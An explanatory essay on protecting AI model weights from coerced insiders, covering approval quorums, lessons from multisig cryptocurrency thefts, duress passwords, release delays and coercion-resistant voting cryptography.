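Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, had a wallet that any three of 11 people could control. In October 2024 thieves infected the computers of at least three of its developers and took about $50 million. The thieves used malware, but someone using threats would also have had 11 people to choose from.

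A large pool becomes useful if the company chooses the approvers at random for each request. Ten custodians can form 120 different groups of three, so a coercer who controls three of them has a 1 in 120 chance that the system will pick those three. Otherwise, the request goes to at least one custodian who is not under threat. Shamir's scheme can't enforce the selection, because any three shares can reconstruct the key. The hardware would have to check separate signatures from the three people selected, and the company would have to stop an administrator from rigging the selection.

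### Forced refusals and lost shares

A coercer may want custodians to block an operation. For instance, someone who had destroyed the running copy of a model might threaten custodians to stop the company from decrypting its backup. Blocking an operation in a k-of-n scheme takes n − k + 1 people, which is three in a 3-of-5 scheme but only one when everyone must agree. If each custodian has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or losing their share, a 2-of-2 scheme fails 9.75 percent of the time, a 5-of-5 scheme about 23 percent, and a 3-of-5 scheme 0.12 percent. The 3-of-5 scheme's risk of a coerced approval is also 0.12 percent if each custodian has an independent 5 percent chance of being coerced into approving, because three people can either approve or block.

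In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design schemes like these, held an election in which the key needed to count the votes was split among three trustees, and all three parts were required. One trustee lost their part, so the association had to throw out the election and hold another, in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

RAND would allow no key recovery at SL5, so losing three of five shares would make the protected copy permanently unreadable. The company could keep a second copy under a separate quorum, but a coercer could then attack the weaker quorum. *Enhanced Controls* recommends writing down the recovery procedure and testing it every year. The test should use a harmless key, and the custodians shouldn't all travel to the same building for it.

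### What shared wallets have taught thieves and companies

A multi-signature wallet is a cryptocurrency account from which money can move only after k of n people sign. These wallets are probably the best test of quorums, because thieves attack them constantly and the resulting transfers are public. Several of the largest thefts from them succeeded without breaking the cryptography.

In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. Moving the money required five of nine keys. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four. Some months earlier, the organisation that held another key had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a period of heavy traffic, and nobody had withdrawn the permission. Breaking into Sky Mavis's systems therefore gave the thieves all five signatures, and nobody noticed the theft for six days.

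The Ronin scheme nominally required five of nine keys, but its security depended on one company. With the same arrangement, a coercer might have needed to threaten only one of that company's engineers. An AI company could make the same mistake by storing all its custodians' shares with one cloud provider, or by letting one help desk replace the custodians' devices.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had compromised a developer's computer at Safe, the supplier of Bybit's wallet software, and used it to alter the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction the staff signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was one of the signers. The signers' devices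 had their own screens, but these displayed the transaction in a technical form that was hard to check.

WazirX, an Indian exchange, had lost about $230 million in a similar way in July 2024. Its wallet needed signatures from both its own staff and an outside custody company, which should have made the approvals somewhat independent. WazirX said the signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. The two companies blamed each other.

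Increasing k wouldn't have helped much in the last two cases, because additional signers would have looked at the same false information. An AI company with five well-protected custodians may have one web developer who maintains the page they use. A coercer who threatened that developer could obtain three valid approvals from custodians who didn't know anything was wrong.

The remedy is easier to apply to weights than to cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency transaction can contain almost any program, but a company needs only a few kinds of request for its weights, such as copying a model to a new site. Each custodian's device could show the model, the destination and the deadline in plain words on its own screen. The signature should cover a fingerprint of the exact file, a short code that changes if the file does. The hardware at the enclave's edge should then check that whatever is about to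 leave matches that fingerprint. At least some custodians should use devices and software from a different supplier, so that one compromised developer can't deceive them all.

As in nuclear custody, the approvers also need to understand what they are approving. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces a US government security control, requires the same for changes to computer systems and makes both approvers accountable.

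### Choosing custodians

Custodians in distant cities would be harder to threaten together than the two Northern Bank officials were. Placing them in separate countries also helps against a government that can detain everyone within its borders. In a 3-of-5 scheme, no country should have more than two custodians, so that no government can force or block a release by threatening only the people it can reach directly.

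The same limit makes sense for employers. If all five custodians work for the company, a chief executive who can dismiss them has some power over every vote. An outside law firm or auditor could hold two shares. Outside custodians would be less able to judge a technical request, so the company would have to give them a short list of permitted operations to check it against. Spreading custodians across organizations also gives a coercer new opportunities, since a small law firm probably has weaker security than an AI company.

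Financial rules already require some of this separation. *Enhanced Controls* suggests at least three approvers from different roles, such as treasury, security and finance, with key shares in several jurisdictions. *Multi-Signature Arrangement*, a 2025 rule for companies that issue stablecoins (digital tokens usually tied to a currency), forbids arrangements that let one person move customers' tokens and requires issuers to reduce the risk of collusion among signers.

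Measures that protect against collusion don't always protect against coercion. Rotating custodians, for example, makes it harder for a dishonest group to form, but it also creates former custodians, whom a coercer might threaten without knowing that their shares no longer work. A company that rotates custodians should probably publicize that old shares expire.

Custodians are safer if the coercer can't find out who they are. Suppose five of 50 engineers with similar jobs are secretly custodians. A coercer who threatened three of the 50 at random would have a 1 in 1,960 chance of picking three custodians. This protection disappears if someone leaks the list or a threatened custodian can name the others. The approval system should therefore pass requests between custodians without showing names. Threshold signatures help because the final signature looks the same whichever three people contributed.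 The company would still need a private record of who approved what, protected as carefully as the key shares.

Custodians' identities can't always be kept secret. The custodians of the main key that authenticates the internet's address system are publicly known, because people around the world need to trust the process. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7*, which covers the staff who operate that key, warns that neglecting personnel security would jeopardise multi-person control. An AI company can publish its quorum rules without naming its custodians.

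### The draft standard and the companies

The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people to approve sensitive commands, a rule known as dual authorisation. Each company decides which commands are sensitive, with emphasis on operations that involve the protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must belong to the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. People at that level go through verified interviews and intensive monitoring, with new checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues also want two authorised people present at all times in the rooms where staff can reach the secure network.

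They argue that dual authorisation is particularly important because private companies can't vet people well enough to rely on vetting against a sophisticated adversary. This is a good argument for a quorum, but two is a small number for a standard that assumes an adversary with a billion dollars. The clause doesn't require the two people to come from different teams, cities or employers. It also accepts either split cryptographic keys or a software approval workflow, which an administrator may be able to override. A later draft could reasonably require split keys for exporting weights and allow software approvals for less dangerous work.

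AI companies disclose little about how their approvals work. Anthropic gave the most detail in its May 2025 security report. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. Anthropic listed coercing employees among the attacks it considered, but described the control mainly as a way to make one compromised account less dangerous. It said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but did not say which controls had them.

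Anthropic again listed two-party approval among ten measures in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. The company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, but doesn't say how many people must approve or who can override them. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI used multi-party approval for granting access to weights and changing infrastructure.

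Approving access is weaker than approving each action. Suppose the imaginary company let two people approve an eight-hour session with the weights. A coerced engineer could then work alone until the session expired. At 10 megabytes a second, the engineer could send out 288 gigabytes, which is about 14 percent of the uncompressed weights but more than a full copy compressed 16-fold. A threshold signature that authorized only one specific transfer would not give the engineer this period of free access.

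### The cost in time

OpenAI says meeting higher security standards in its research environments has required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays to frontier research. The statement covers security as a whole, including a pause in some work, so it doesn't show how much time approvals alone add.

If each custodian takes two hours on average to reply and is equally likely to reply at any moment, a request that needs two particular people takes three hours on average, and one that needs all five takes more than four and a half. With any three of five, the average wait is 94 minutes, because the two slowest replies don't matter. For a few weight exports a year, that wait is trivial, even with an added delay before the export takes effect.

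Everyday research would take much more staff time to review. Having three people review each of the imaginary company's 200 programs a day would take about 19 full-time jobs instead of six, so a quorum of three is best kept for rare operations.

Appointing more custodians without raising k saves time, so companies will be tempted to do it. Allowing any three of ten to approve would cut the average wait from 94 minutes to 40, but by the earlier figures it would also make a coerced approval about ten times as likely when threats are independent.

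## Signalling duress and delaying what was approved

If a coercer controls three of the imaginary company's five custodians, their approvals are valid and the hardware at the edge of the enclave will let the weights out. Two defences can still help. One of the custodians may manage to warn the company while seeming to obey, and an enforced wait before the release may give the company time to act on the warning. Banks and shops have tried both, and have had more success making robbers wait than getting warnings from victims.

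### The burglar and the cash machine

Many burglar alarms accept both a normal code and a panic password that silently calls for help. *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) calls this scheme 2P, for two passwords, and shows that it protects people only in a narrow set of situations.

In this threat model, the coercer knows how the system works but not the passwords, and can watch what the victim types. The coercer can make the victim log in repeatedly, using a different password each time. The coercer can also make the victim write down every password they know, and can then pick one at random, which defeats any plan to use the panic password first.

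Whether a panic password helps against such a coercer depends on four things:

- how long the coercer can keep up the pressure
- whether the system reacts to a panic password visibly, invisibly or both
- whether the coercer must avoid setting off any alarm, or only needs one log-in to be genuine
- whether the coercer is trying to catch the victim cheating, or the victim wants to prove that they aren't.

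In the last case, an employee sells their access. The buyer, like a kidnapper, can't tell a real password from a panic password, so the scheme also makes employees less attractive to bribe.

An office alarm can have two passwords, a normal one and one that also silently calls for help. A burglar who forces someone to switch off the alarm has to avoid that call altogether, so making the victim enter both passwords doesn't help. The burglar can still make the victim write down both and then choose one, which avoids the call half the time. Clark and Hengartner think the remaining risk of capture is probably enough to deter most burglars.

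Suppose a cash machine gives out marked banknotes when someone enters a panic PIN. A robber can make the victim withdraw money twice, with a different PIN each time, and work out later which bundle is unmarked. Someone coercing an insider to release model weights is in much the same position. They need only one genuine approval, and an alarm matters to them only if somebody acts on it before they receive the file.

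### Asking for a second password

To stop the robber, Clark and Hengartner propose 2P-lock, which locks the account if anyone enters two different valid passwords within a set period and keeps it locked until the robber would have had to leave. The account locks regardless of which password came first, so the robber can't tell from the lock which one is real. The robber can still pick one of the two passwords at random and be right half the time. Giving the victim three panic passwords instead of one would reduce that to a quarter.

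2P-lock has a serious weakness in an office, where a coercer may know that the victim logged in normally an hour ago. If the victim's password then locks the account, the coercer can tell that it was a panic password. Someone who logs in four times a day is almost always exposed to this. A custodian who approves a release once a month usually isn't, so approvals should have their own password, separate from the one for daily work.

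Locking an account is also no use against a coercer who can wait, such as an abusive partner or a government. They can keep asking for another password until the victim runs out, so the victim needs an almost endless supply of panic passwords. The simplest solution is to treat every wrong password as a panic password, but then every typing mistake raises an alarm. Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words. The system treats any other five dictionary words as a panic password and anything else as an error. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 2⁷³ possible passwords (73 bits of security), so the victim can invent false ones for as long as the coercer keeps asking. Most typing mistakes would produce a non-word, which the system rejects without raising an alarm. Clark and Hengartner expected the scheme to work but didn't test it on users.

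They also describe a version with pictures, in which the user clicks on one spot in each of five images. If the images show car parks, for example, a click on any car might be valid, but only one car in each image is correct.

A coercer can bypass all these schemes by forcing the victim to reset the password. Staff should therefore set and change panic passwords only in person, in a place where nobody can threaten them. They must do this before any threat arises, because a victim under constant watch cannot privately agree on a signal later.

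It also helps if everyone has a duress code. Specter argues in *On Deniability and Duress* that phone makers should build them into every phone, because a border guard who finds special software on a journalist's phone may become more suspicious and more violent. A company that gives duress codes only to its custodians would create a similar problem, since having one would mark a person as worth threatening.

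### A password that nobody can tell

A coercer can't force someone to reveal a password they don't consciously know. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tested whether people could learn such a password without noticing, much as they learn to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

Participants played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and they had to press the right key as each circle reached the bottom. The game repeatedly included a secret sequence of 30 keys, mixed with random ones. The sequence used each of the 30 possible pairs of different keys exactly once, so no key or pair stood out by appearing more often. There are about 248 billion such sequences, which gives 38 bits of security. Training took 30 to 45 minutes. To log in, a user played for another five or six minutes, and the system compared their performance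 on the secret sequence with that on two others.

Right after training, 35 participants hit 79.2 percent of the keys in their own sequence and 70.6 percent in unfamiliar ones. They seem to have had only a vague sense of what they had learned. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the familiarity of their own sequence at 6.5 on average and that of the others at 5.15.

The effect was clear for the group but often too weak to identify an individual. Right after training, 25 of the 35 people passed the test, and 15 of another 32 passed a week later. After two weeks, 49 of 80 passed a test twice as long. A company using such a test would lock out roughly a quarter to a half of its legitimate staff. Up to 5 percent of people who had learned nothing could also pass by luck.

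Bojinov and colleagues calculated the chance that a coercer who tested 100 captured users 100,000 times each would find a working sequence. They put it at about 1 in 65,000, although their own figures give about 1 in 25,000. Either would be excellent security, but that matters little if one impostor in 20 can pass the test by luck. The researchers expected longer training to make the test more reliable.

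The coercer can also force the victim to play the game, so the design doesn't allow remote log-ins and assumes that a guard at the door checks that a real person is playing without electronic help. A key locked inside hardware in a guarded building would give an AI company most of the same protection, with far fewer failed log-ins.

### Warnings that London ignored

During the Second World War, Allied radio operators in occupied Europe had duress signals called security checks. Operators put small features, such as deliberate mistakes, into genuine messages and left them out or changed them if captured.

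German police captured Hubert Lauwers, an operator in the Netherlands for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), in March 1942 and forced him to transmit. According to The Independent, he was confident London would notice his false security check. Instead, London told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans captured when he arrived on 27 March, and more agents followed. The deception lasted about 18 months, during which SOE believed it had 62 underground networks with around 420 Dutch members, according to Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*. The Germans later killed most of the captured agents.

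A similar warning had worked a few weeks earlier. The Germans captured Willem van der Reyden, who worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and made him send a message. He left out his security check, and MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*.

Both men did what their training required, but their outcomes differed because of who received the message. Radio messages often arrived garbled, so SOE's staff could always blame a missing check on poor reception or a tired operator. They also badly wanted their networks to be real. A manager at an AI company who is waiting for a model to reach a new data centre might explain away an alarm just as easily, so at least the first response to a signal should be automatic.

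### Cash machines without an emergency PIN

For years people have passed on a rumour that entering a PIN backwards at a cash machine calls the police. In 2009 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the idea. The FTC's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever had an emergency PIN. Joseph Zingher, who patented one version in 1998, couldn't get banks in Kansas to try it even for free.

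The banks were mainly worried about their customers' safety. A frightened customer may struggle to reverse a PIN, which could have up to 12 digits at Bank of America, and a robber may think the customer is stalling. Wells Fargo said it was safest to do what the attacker demanded. The FTC found no evidence that emergency PINs would put customers in more danger, but it also had no evidence that they wouldn't, because nobody had used one.

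In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo put alarm buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. The buttons produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove them. In Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, most people who pressed the button thought it would call customer service. The manufacturer later changed the design so that the button worked only after someone inserted a card, and said that this greatly reduced false alarms. The manufacturer also advised victims to press the button only after the robber had left.

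An AI company has some advantages over a bank, because it can train its staff and have them practise, and passers-by can't press its alarm buttons out of curiosity. But trained users make mistakes too. The FTC quotes a warning from the alarm industry that people easily confuse their duress code with their normal one, which sends armed police to the site when the user thinks the alarm is off.

*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) reports a survey of 281 people which suggests that the public would welcome duress passwords in some settings. Respondents saw a use for them in critical institutions, where a successful attack could do serious harm, and in personal accounts such as banking. The survey asked for people's views, so it can't show how many would enter a duress password with an attacker beside them.

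### Fifty false alarms for each real one

Suppose 50 employees with access to the weight enclave each log in 20 times a week for 50 weeks a year, making 50,000 log-ins in total. If someone enters the panic password by mistake once in 10,000 log-ins, the company gets five false alarms a year. If a coercer threatens one of these employees every ten years, and that employee always sends the signal, the company gets an average of 0.1 real alarms a year. Only about 2 percent of alarms (0.1 / 5.1) are then real.

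More generally, the proportion is

R × u / (R × u + N × e)

where R is the number of real threats a year, u is the chance that a victim sends the signal, N is the number of log-ins a year and e is the chance of a slip at each one. The table shows two ways to improve it, still assuming one real threat every ten years.

| Where the panic password applies | False alarms a year | Real alarms if every victim signals | Real alarms if one in four signals |
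|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 log-ins, one slip in 10,000 | 5 | 2% | 0.5% |
| All 50,000 log-ins, one slip in a million | 0.05 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 custodian approvals, one slip in 10,000 | 0.01 | 91% | 71% |

The last row assumes that five custodians each handle 20 requests a year. With so few entries, even a fairly error-prone password would cause a false alarm only about once a century. If real threats against custodians were as rare and every victim signalled, about half the alarms would be real. A password used only by custodians would not detect threats against anyone else, such as an engineer inside the enclave.

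Cash machines are a much harder case. An Illinois banking regulator quoted by the FTC estimated that there was about one crime for every 3.5 million transactions. If customers signalled duress by mistake once in every 10,000 transactions, there would be 350 false alarms for each real one, even if every victim signalled.

A company could investigate five false alarms a year, but the people who respond may get used to them. After ten years they will have seen about 50 false alarms and perhaps one real threat, and they may ignore the next alarm as SOE ignored the warning in Lauwers's messages. Regular drills would help because staff would practise the full response.

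### What the coercer sees next

When someone enters a panic password, nothing visible should change. The confirmation and the amount of data sent over the network should be the same as usual, in case the coercer is watching. Delaying only suspicious requests is dangerous because the delay could tip off the coercer. If every release takes 24 hours anyway, the system can accept the coerced approval and start the usual countdown while it alerts a response team.

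That team should be small, work at another site and have no part in approving releases. It shouldn't phone the victim to check on them, because the coercer may be listening. Clark and Hengartner assume that whoever runs the system is trustworthy, but an administrator who can read the alarm records could also be coerced into revealing who sent the signal. The company should keep these records where ordinary administrators can't read them. The police and the company also need a plan for reaching the victim and their family safely.

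Decoys are less promising. The system could show false data in response to a panic password, but the coercer could demand another password and compare the results. Clark and Hengartner point out that the system would need an endless supply of different, believable data, because anything that appeared twice would look fake. Fake card numbers are easy to generate, but each convincing fake model would be very expensive to train.

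The company eventually has to cancel the release, and the coercer will wonder why. Suppose the coercer thinks there is an even chance that the victim sent a signal. If the company's ordinary checks would catch only 10 percent of improper releases without a signal, a cancellation raises the coercer's estimate to 91 percent. If those checks would catch 80 percent, the estimate rises only to 56 percent. So a thorough review of every release also protects the victim, because it gives the coercer another believable explanation for the cancellation.

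If an employee signals duress during an ordinary log-in, the best response is probably to let them in with their usual permissions. Cutting them off would reveal the signal to the coercer, and those permissions shouldn't allow them to do anything irreversible within minutes.

### Time locks and vaults

When someone at a cash machine signals duress, the police often arrive too late. According to 2006 federal figures quoted by the FTC, police reached about 26 percent of reported robberies within five minutes and 65 percent within ten. Most robbers need less time than that. Only a delay that the victim cannot shorten gives anyone a reliable chance to respond.

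In the nineteenth century, American bank robbers would seize cashiers at home at night and force them to open the vault. In the 1870s James Sargent, a lock maker in Rochester, New York, began selling clockwork locks that kept a vault shut until a set hour, even to someone who had the combination. Robbers then had little reason to kidnap a cashier for the night.

Modern time-delay safes open only after a delay, often of several minutes, once someone has entered the correct code. In 2015 the American pharmacy chain CVS installed them in its Indianapolis shops, where robbers had been stealing opioid painkillers, and put up signs advertising them. The company later reported a 70 percent fall in robberies at those shops. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since CVS chose a city where robberies were unusually common, and some robbers may have moved on to other pharmacies. The CVS result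 is still better evidence than any available for emergency PINs.

Cryptocurrency vaults apply the same idea to irreversible transfers. Coinbase, a large American exchange, introduced one in 2014 that holds withdrawals for 48 hours and notifies the owner, who can cancel them. In 2016 Malte Möser, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer proposed building such a delay into Bitcoin itself. Money leaving a vault would stay locked for a set period, during which the holder of a separate recovery key could send it back.

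These vaults work well against a thief who has stolen a password, because the owner can still cancel. They help much less if a kidnapper is holding the owner and nobody else can cancel, so the power to cancel has to belong to people the coercer doesn't control.

### Three approvals and no objections

At the imaginary company, a release needs three approvals, but any one person on a list should be able to cancel it during the 24-hour delay. The list could include all five custodians and a security desk in another city. A coercer who controlled three custodians would also have to control or deceive the other two and the desk. A threatened custodian could cancel legitimate releases, but that would usually delay them by only another day.

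The delay also has to include working hours. If someone approves a release on Saturday morning and it takes effect on Sunday, it may go out before anyone looks at it. The company could let releases take effect only on weekday afternoons, much as banks set their time locks to open during business hours. Reviewers should use the delay to confirm that the recipient is expecting the file and to speak to the person who first asked for the release.

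Any change that shortens the delay should itself wait 24 hours, or a coercer would first have the custodians reduce the delay to zero. Changes to people's access can be delayed too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, at their highest security level, a formal review and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the most sensitive research groups. A company could similarly make new custodians wait a month before their approvals count. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' overview of measures for all five security levels doesn't include a duress signal.

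Suppose a coercer needs four hours to get three approvals. Without a delay, the coercer can let the victims go after that, provided the file leaves quickly. With a 24-hour delay, the coercer has to keep them quiet for 28 hours. Suppose also that, for each household, there is a 3 percent chance every hour that a neighbour, teacher or colleague notices something wrong.

| Delay | Time held | Chance that someone notices, one household | Three households |
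|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 11% | 31% |
| 24 hours | 28 hours | 57% | 92% |
| 72 hours | 76 hours | 90% | 99.9% |

With three households, the first day of delay adds most of the chance of detection, and two more days add little. But this depends heavily on the 3 percent hourly chance that someone notices a given household, which is only a guess. If a careful coercer reduces it to 0.3 percent, the chance that someone notices any of the three within 28 hours is only 22 percent. The Northern Bank gang held two households for about a day, which suggests that a well-prepared gang can avoid being noticed for that long.

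If the output limit applied to approved releases, sending the weights would add to the wait. A company shouldn't rely on this extra delay, because compression could reduce it to a few hours.

A delay will not outlast a government that can threaten a custodian's parents for years. Against such a coercer, the delay helps only if a reviewer spots the improper release or the custodian trusts the company enough to warn it.

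### The danger of a longer wait

The obvious objection to a delay is that it keeps frightened people in danger for longer. The delay might also protect the company's model at its employees' expense.

In September 1876 the James–Younger gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota. The acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, told them that the safe had a time lock and wouldn't open, though it was actually unlocked. The robbers beat him and held a knife to his throat, and one of them shot him dead as they left. They never tried the safe door. Heywood's story saved most of the money, but robbers who suspect that a victim is lying about a delay may become more violent.

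On the figures above, a 24-hour delay makes an attack last up to seven times as long. If the danger to victims is proportional to the time they spend under threat, the number of attacks would have to fall by about 86 percent to keep the total danger the same, which is more than the fall CVS reported. But most attacks might not last the full 28 hours. If someone notices as often as in the table, and the police end the attack immediately, the average length with three households is about 10.6 hours, compared with 3.5 hours without a delay. A fall of two-thirds would then be enough. Neither calculation is very reliable, because the most dangerous moments may be the first few minutes and the arrival of the police.

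Even so, a delay is probably safer than a victim's attempt to stall. The banks feared that a robber would blame a customer who fumbled with a PIN, but nobody at the scene can control a countdown that applies to every release. The coercer has to believe this, preferably before choosing a victim, which is why CVS put up signs. An AI company could publish the length of its delay and state that people outside the approving group can cancel a release.

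Publishing the delay won't protect an employee from a coercer who hasn't read about it or who has planned for a day-long kidnapping. Kidnappers held David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, for more than a day. Before accepting the job, custodians should know that the delay could prolong an attack on them, and they should be free to refuse.

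## Election cryptography that lets a victim seem to obey

A panic password works only if the coercer can't tell it from a real one. Election cryptographers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s, with voters in place of custodians. They specify what a coercer may see and demand, and try to prove that the victim can still disobey safely. Some of their methods would suit approvals by an AI company's custodians. These methods do much less to protect the weights themselves, because a coercer who receives a file can run it.

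### What counts as getting away with it

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt begin with two ways in which a threatened voter can behave. She can obey, handing over whatever the coercer wants and following every instruction, or she can follow an evasion strategy that the system's designers have prepared for her. A voting system is coercion resistant if it offers a strategy that meets two conditions, whatever the coercer does:

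1. The voter achieves her aim, such as having her own choice counted, with overwhelming probability. The chance of failure must become negligible as the cryptographic keys get longer.
2. The coercer can tell evasion from obedience only with a probability bounded by some number δ (delta).

*An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (Küsters and Truderung, 2009) had already based a definition on such a strategy. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) turns the second condition into a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the voter obeys or evades, and the coercer looks at everything public and guesses which the voter did. Blind guessing is right half the time, and δ is the highest success rate any coercer can reach.

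Even a perfect system usually leaves δ above 50 percent, because an election has to publish its result. If a coercer orders a vote for a candidate whom almost nobody supports, and that candidate gets no votes, the coercer knows the voter disobeyed. At best, designers can ensure that the coercer learns nothing except the result.

Coercion resistance is hard to define correctly. Haines and Smyth (2019) examined four definitions in *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance* and judged three unsuitable.

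An older and weaker property, receipt-freeness, means that a voter can't prove how she voted even if she wants to, for instance to sell her vote. That defeats a coercer who asks for evidence afterwards. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, listed three attacks that it doesn't defeat:

- The coercer makes the voter submit a randomly composed ballot, which probably wastes her vote although neither of them knows whom it was for.
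- The coercer orders her not to vote, and checks the list of people who did.
- The coercer demands her secret key and votes in her place.

Someone who threatens a custodian could similarly order them to ignore a request, or take their device and PIN and approve one. A company that only makes sure its custodians can't prove how they voted is still vulnerable to both attacks, which are harder to prevent.

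### The 2005 scheme, step by step

Juels and colleagues also designed a voting system to meet their stricter standard. Its main idea is that voters don't identify themselves when they vote. Each ballot contains a hidden credential, and officials can check whether it is valid without learning whose it is.

1. *Setup.* The talliers, who will count the votes, jointly create a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only a majority of the talliers together can decrypt.
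2. *Registration.* A registrar checks that the voter is eligible and gives her a long random number as her credential. The registrar encrypts the same number and publishes the result beside her name on the voter roll.
3. *Faking.* If someone demands the credential, the voter makes up another random number and hands that over. If the coercer asks again, she repeats it.
4. *Voting.* In private, the voter encrypts her choice and her real credential and posts both on a public bulletin board, through a channel that hides who sent them. She attaches zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They show that she knows what she encrypted and that her choice is a listed candidate.
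5. *Removing duplicates.* The talliers compare the encrypted credentials in pairs and keep only one ballot for each credential.
6. *Mixing.* A series of servers shuffles the ballots and encrypts them afresh, so that nobody can match a ballot going in with one coming out. The servers do the same to the voter roll.
7. *Checking.* The talliers compare the credential on each ballot with those on the shuffled roll, and discard any ballot that has no match.
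8. *Counting.* The talliers decrypt the remaining choices and publish the total, with a proof that they counted correctly.

The talliers compare credentials without decrypting them, using what cryptographers call a plaintext equivalence test. To encrypt a credential σ, the voter picks a random number a and computes g₁ᵃ, g₂ᵃ and σ × hᵃ, where g₁, g₂ and h are public. The voter picks a new a each time, so the same credential looks different on every ballot. The talliers divide one encrypted credential by another, part by part, to get an encryption of σ₁/σ₂. They then raise this to a secret random power and decrypt the result, which is 1 if the credentials match and a meaningless number if they don't.

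A coercer who has a fake credential can cast a ballot with it and see the ballot appear on the board. The talliers throw it out only after the mixing, when nobody can tell which ballot it was. The coercer still learns how many ballots had bad credentials, so officials or volunteers should also post some ballots with bad credentials.

Without the proof that the voter chose a listed candidate, a coercer could order someone to vote for a particular string of random letters and then look for those letters in the published results.

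### Comparisons, costs and conditions

If each of n voters casts one ballot, the talliers need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to find duplicates and up to n² to check the ballots against the roll. The total is up to about 1.5 million comparisons for 1,000 voters and 1.5 trillion for a million. Juels and colleagues accepted that the scheme was practical only for small elections. An AI company with five custodians would need at most 35 comparisons, so the amount of computation would not be an obstacle.

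Its assumptions are a bigger concern. The scheme requires that nobody watches the voter receive her credential or later obtains a record of it, and that the registrar doesn't leak it. Juels and colleagues suggest registering in person or by post. They add that if registration isn't trustworthy, the election has worse problems than coercion, because someone could tamper with the votes directly.

The voter also needs an unobserved moment to cast her real vote and an anonymous channel to send it through. The scheme can protect her from a coercer who makes threats from a distance, but not from one who watches her the whole time.

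A company can meet the first condition far more easily than a country can, because it only has to bring five people into a guarded room. It can't guarantee the second, because a gang holding a custodian's family may keep watching the custodian until it receives the weights.

Qiao and colleagues report that in 2024 Véronique Cortier and others found a statistical attack on the scheme itself. The attack uses information that leaks when people vote more than once. The fix makes counting even slower, though the delay wouldn't be noticeable with only five custodians.

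### Getting people to use fake credentials

In 2008 Michael Clarkson, Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers turned the scheme into a working system called Civitas, which replaced the single registrar with several. *Caveat Coercitor*, by Grewal, Ryan and colleagues, explains that each registrar gives the voter a share, and the sum of the shares is her credential. To fake a credential, she replaces one share and forges the proof that came with it. This protects her even if the coercer controls all but one of the registrars. However, she must replace the share from the honest registrar, so she has to know which one that is.

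Few people could do this by hand. Other researchers proposed a smart card that would use the real credential when the voter typed her PIN and a fake one when she typed anything else. For *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems*, Krips and Willemson asked a representative of the card maker Gemalto about such cards and found that manufacturers were reluctant to add features with such limited use. They also cite a 2018 study of a related system, in which more than 90 percent of participants didn't understand what casting a fake vote did.

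Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) replace the smart card with paper in *TRIP*, the registration stage of their voting system, Votegral. The voter goes into a booth with a kiosk and a pile of envelopes, each printed with a random code. For a real credential, the kiosk prints the first part of a receipt, the voter picks an envelope and scans it, and the kiosk prints the rest. For a fake one, the voter scans an envelope first and the kiosk prints the whole receipt at once. She puts each receipt in its envelope and marks it in a way only she understands.

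The order of these steps proves to the voter that the real credential is real. The receipt contains a zero-knowledge proof in three parts: a commitment from the kiosk, a random challenge from the voter and the kiosk's response. If the kiosk has to commit before it receives the challenge, it can respond correctly only if the credential is real, but if it receives the challenge first, it can choose a response and work backwards to a commitment that fits. The finished receipts look alike. The voter knows which is real because she watched the kiosk print them, but she can't prove it to anyone else. She can also print as many fakes as she likes, so a coercer who demands all her credentials never knows whether there is another.

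Votegral also counts votes much faster than Civitas. Merino and colleagues, who built Votegral, measured about 25 hours to count a million votes and estimate that Civitas would need 1,768 years.

*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) tested TRIP on 150 people recruited in a park in Boston. The study showed fake credentials to 120 of them and used the other 30 as a control group. Some participants unknowingly used a kiosk that cheated by issuing only fake credentials.

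| What participants did or said | Share |
|---|---|
| Created their credentials without help | 87% of all 150 |
| Created their credentials and used them properly | 83% of all 150 |
| Understood what fake credentials were for | 96% of the 120 |
| Would create fake credentials in a real election | 53% of the 120 |
| Voted with a fake credential by mistake | 10% of the 120 |
| Noticed and reported the cheating kiosk, after instruction about security | 47% of those who met it |
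| Noticed and reported it without that instruction | 10% of those who met it |

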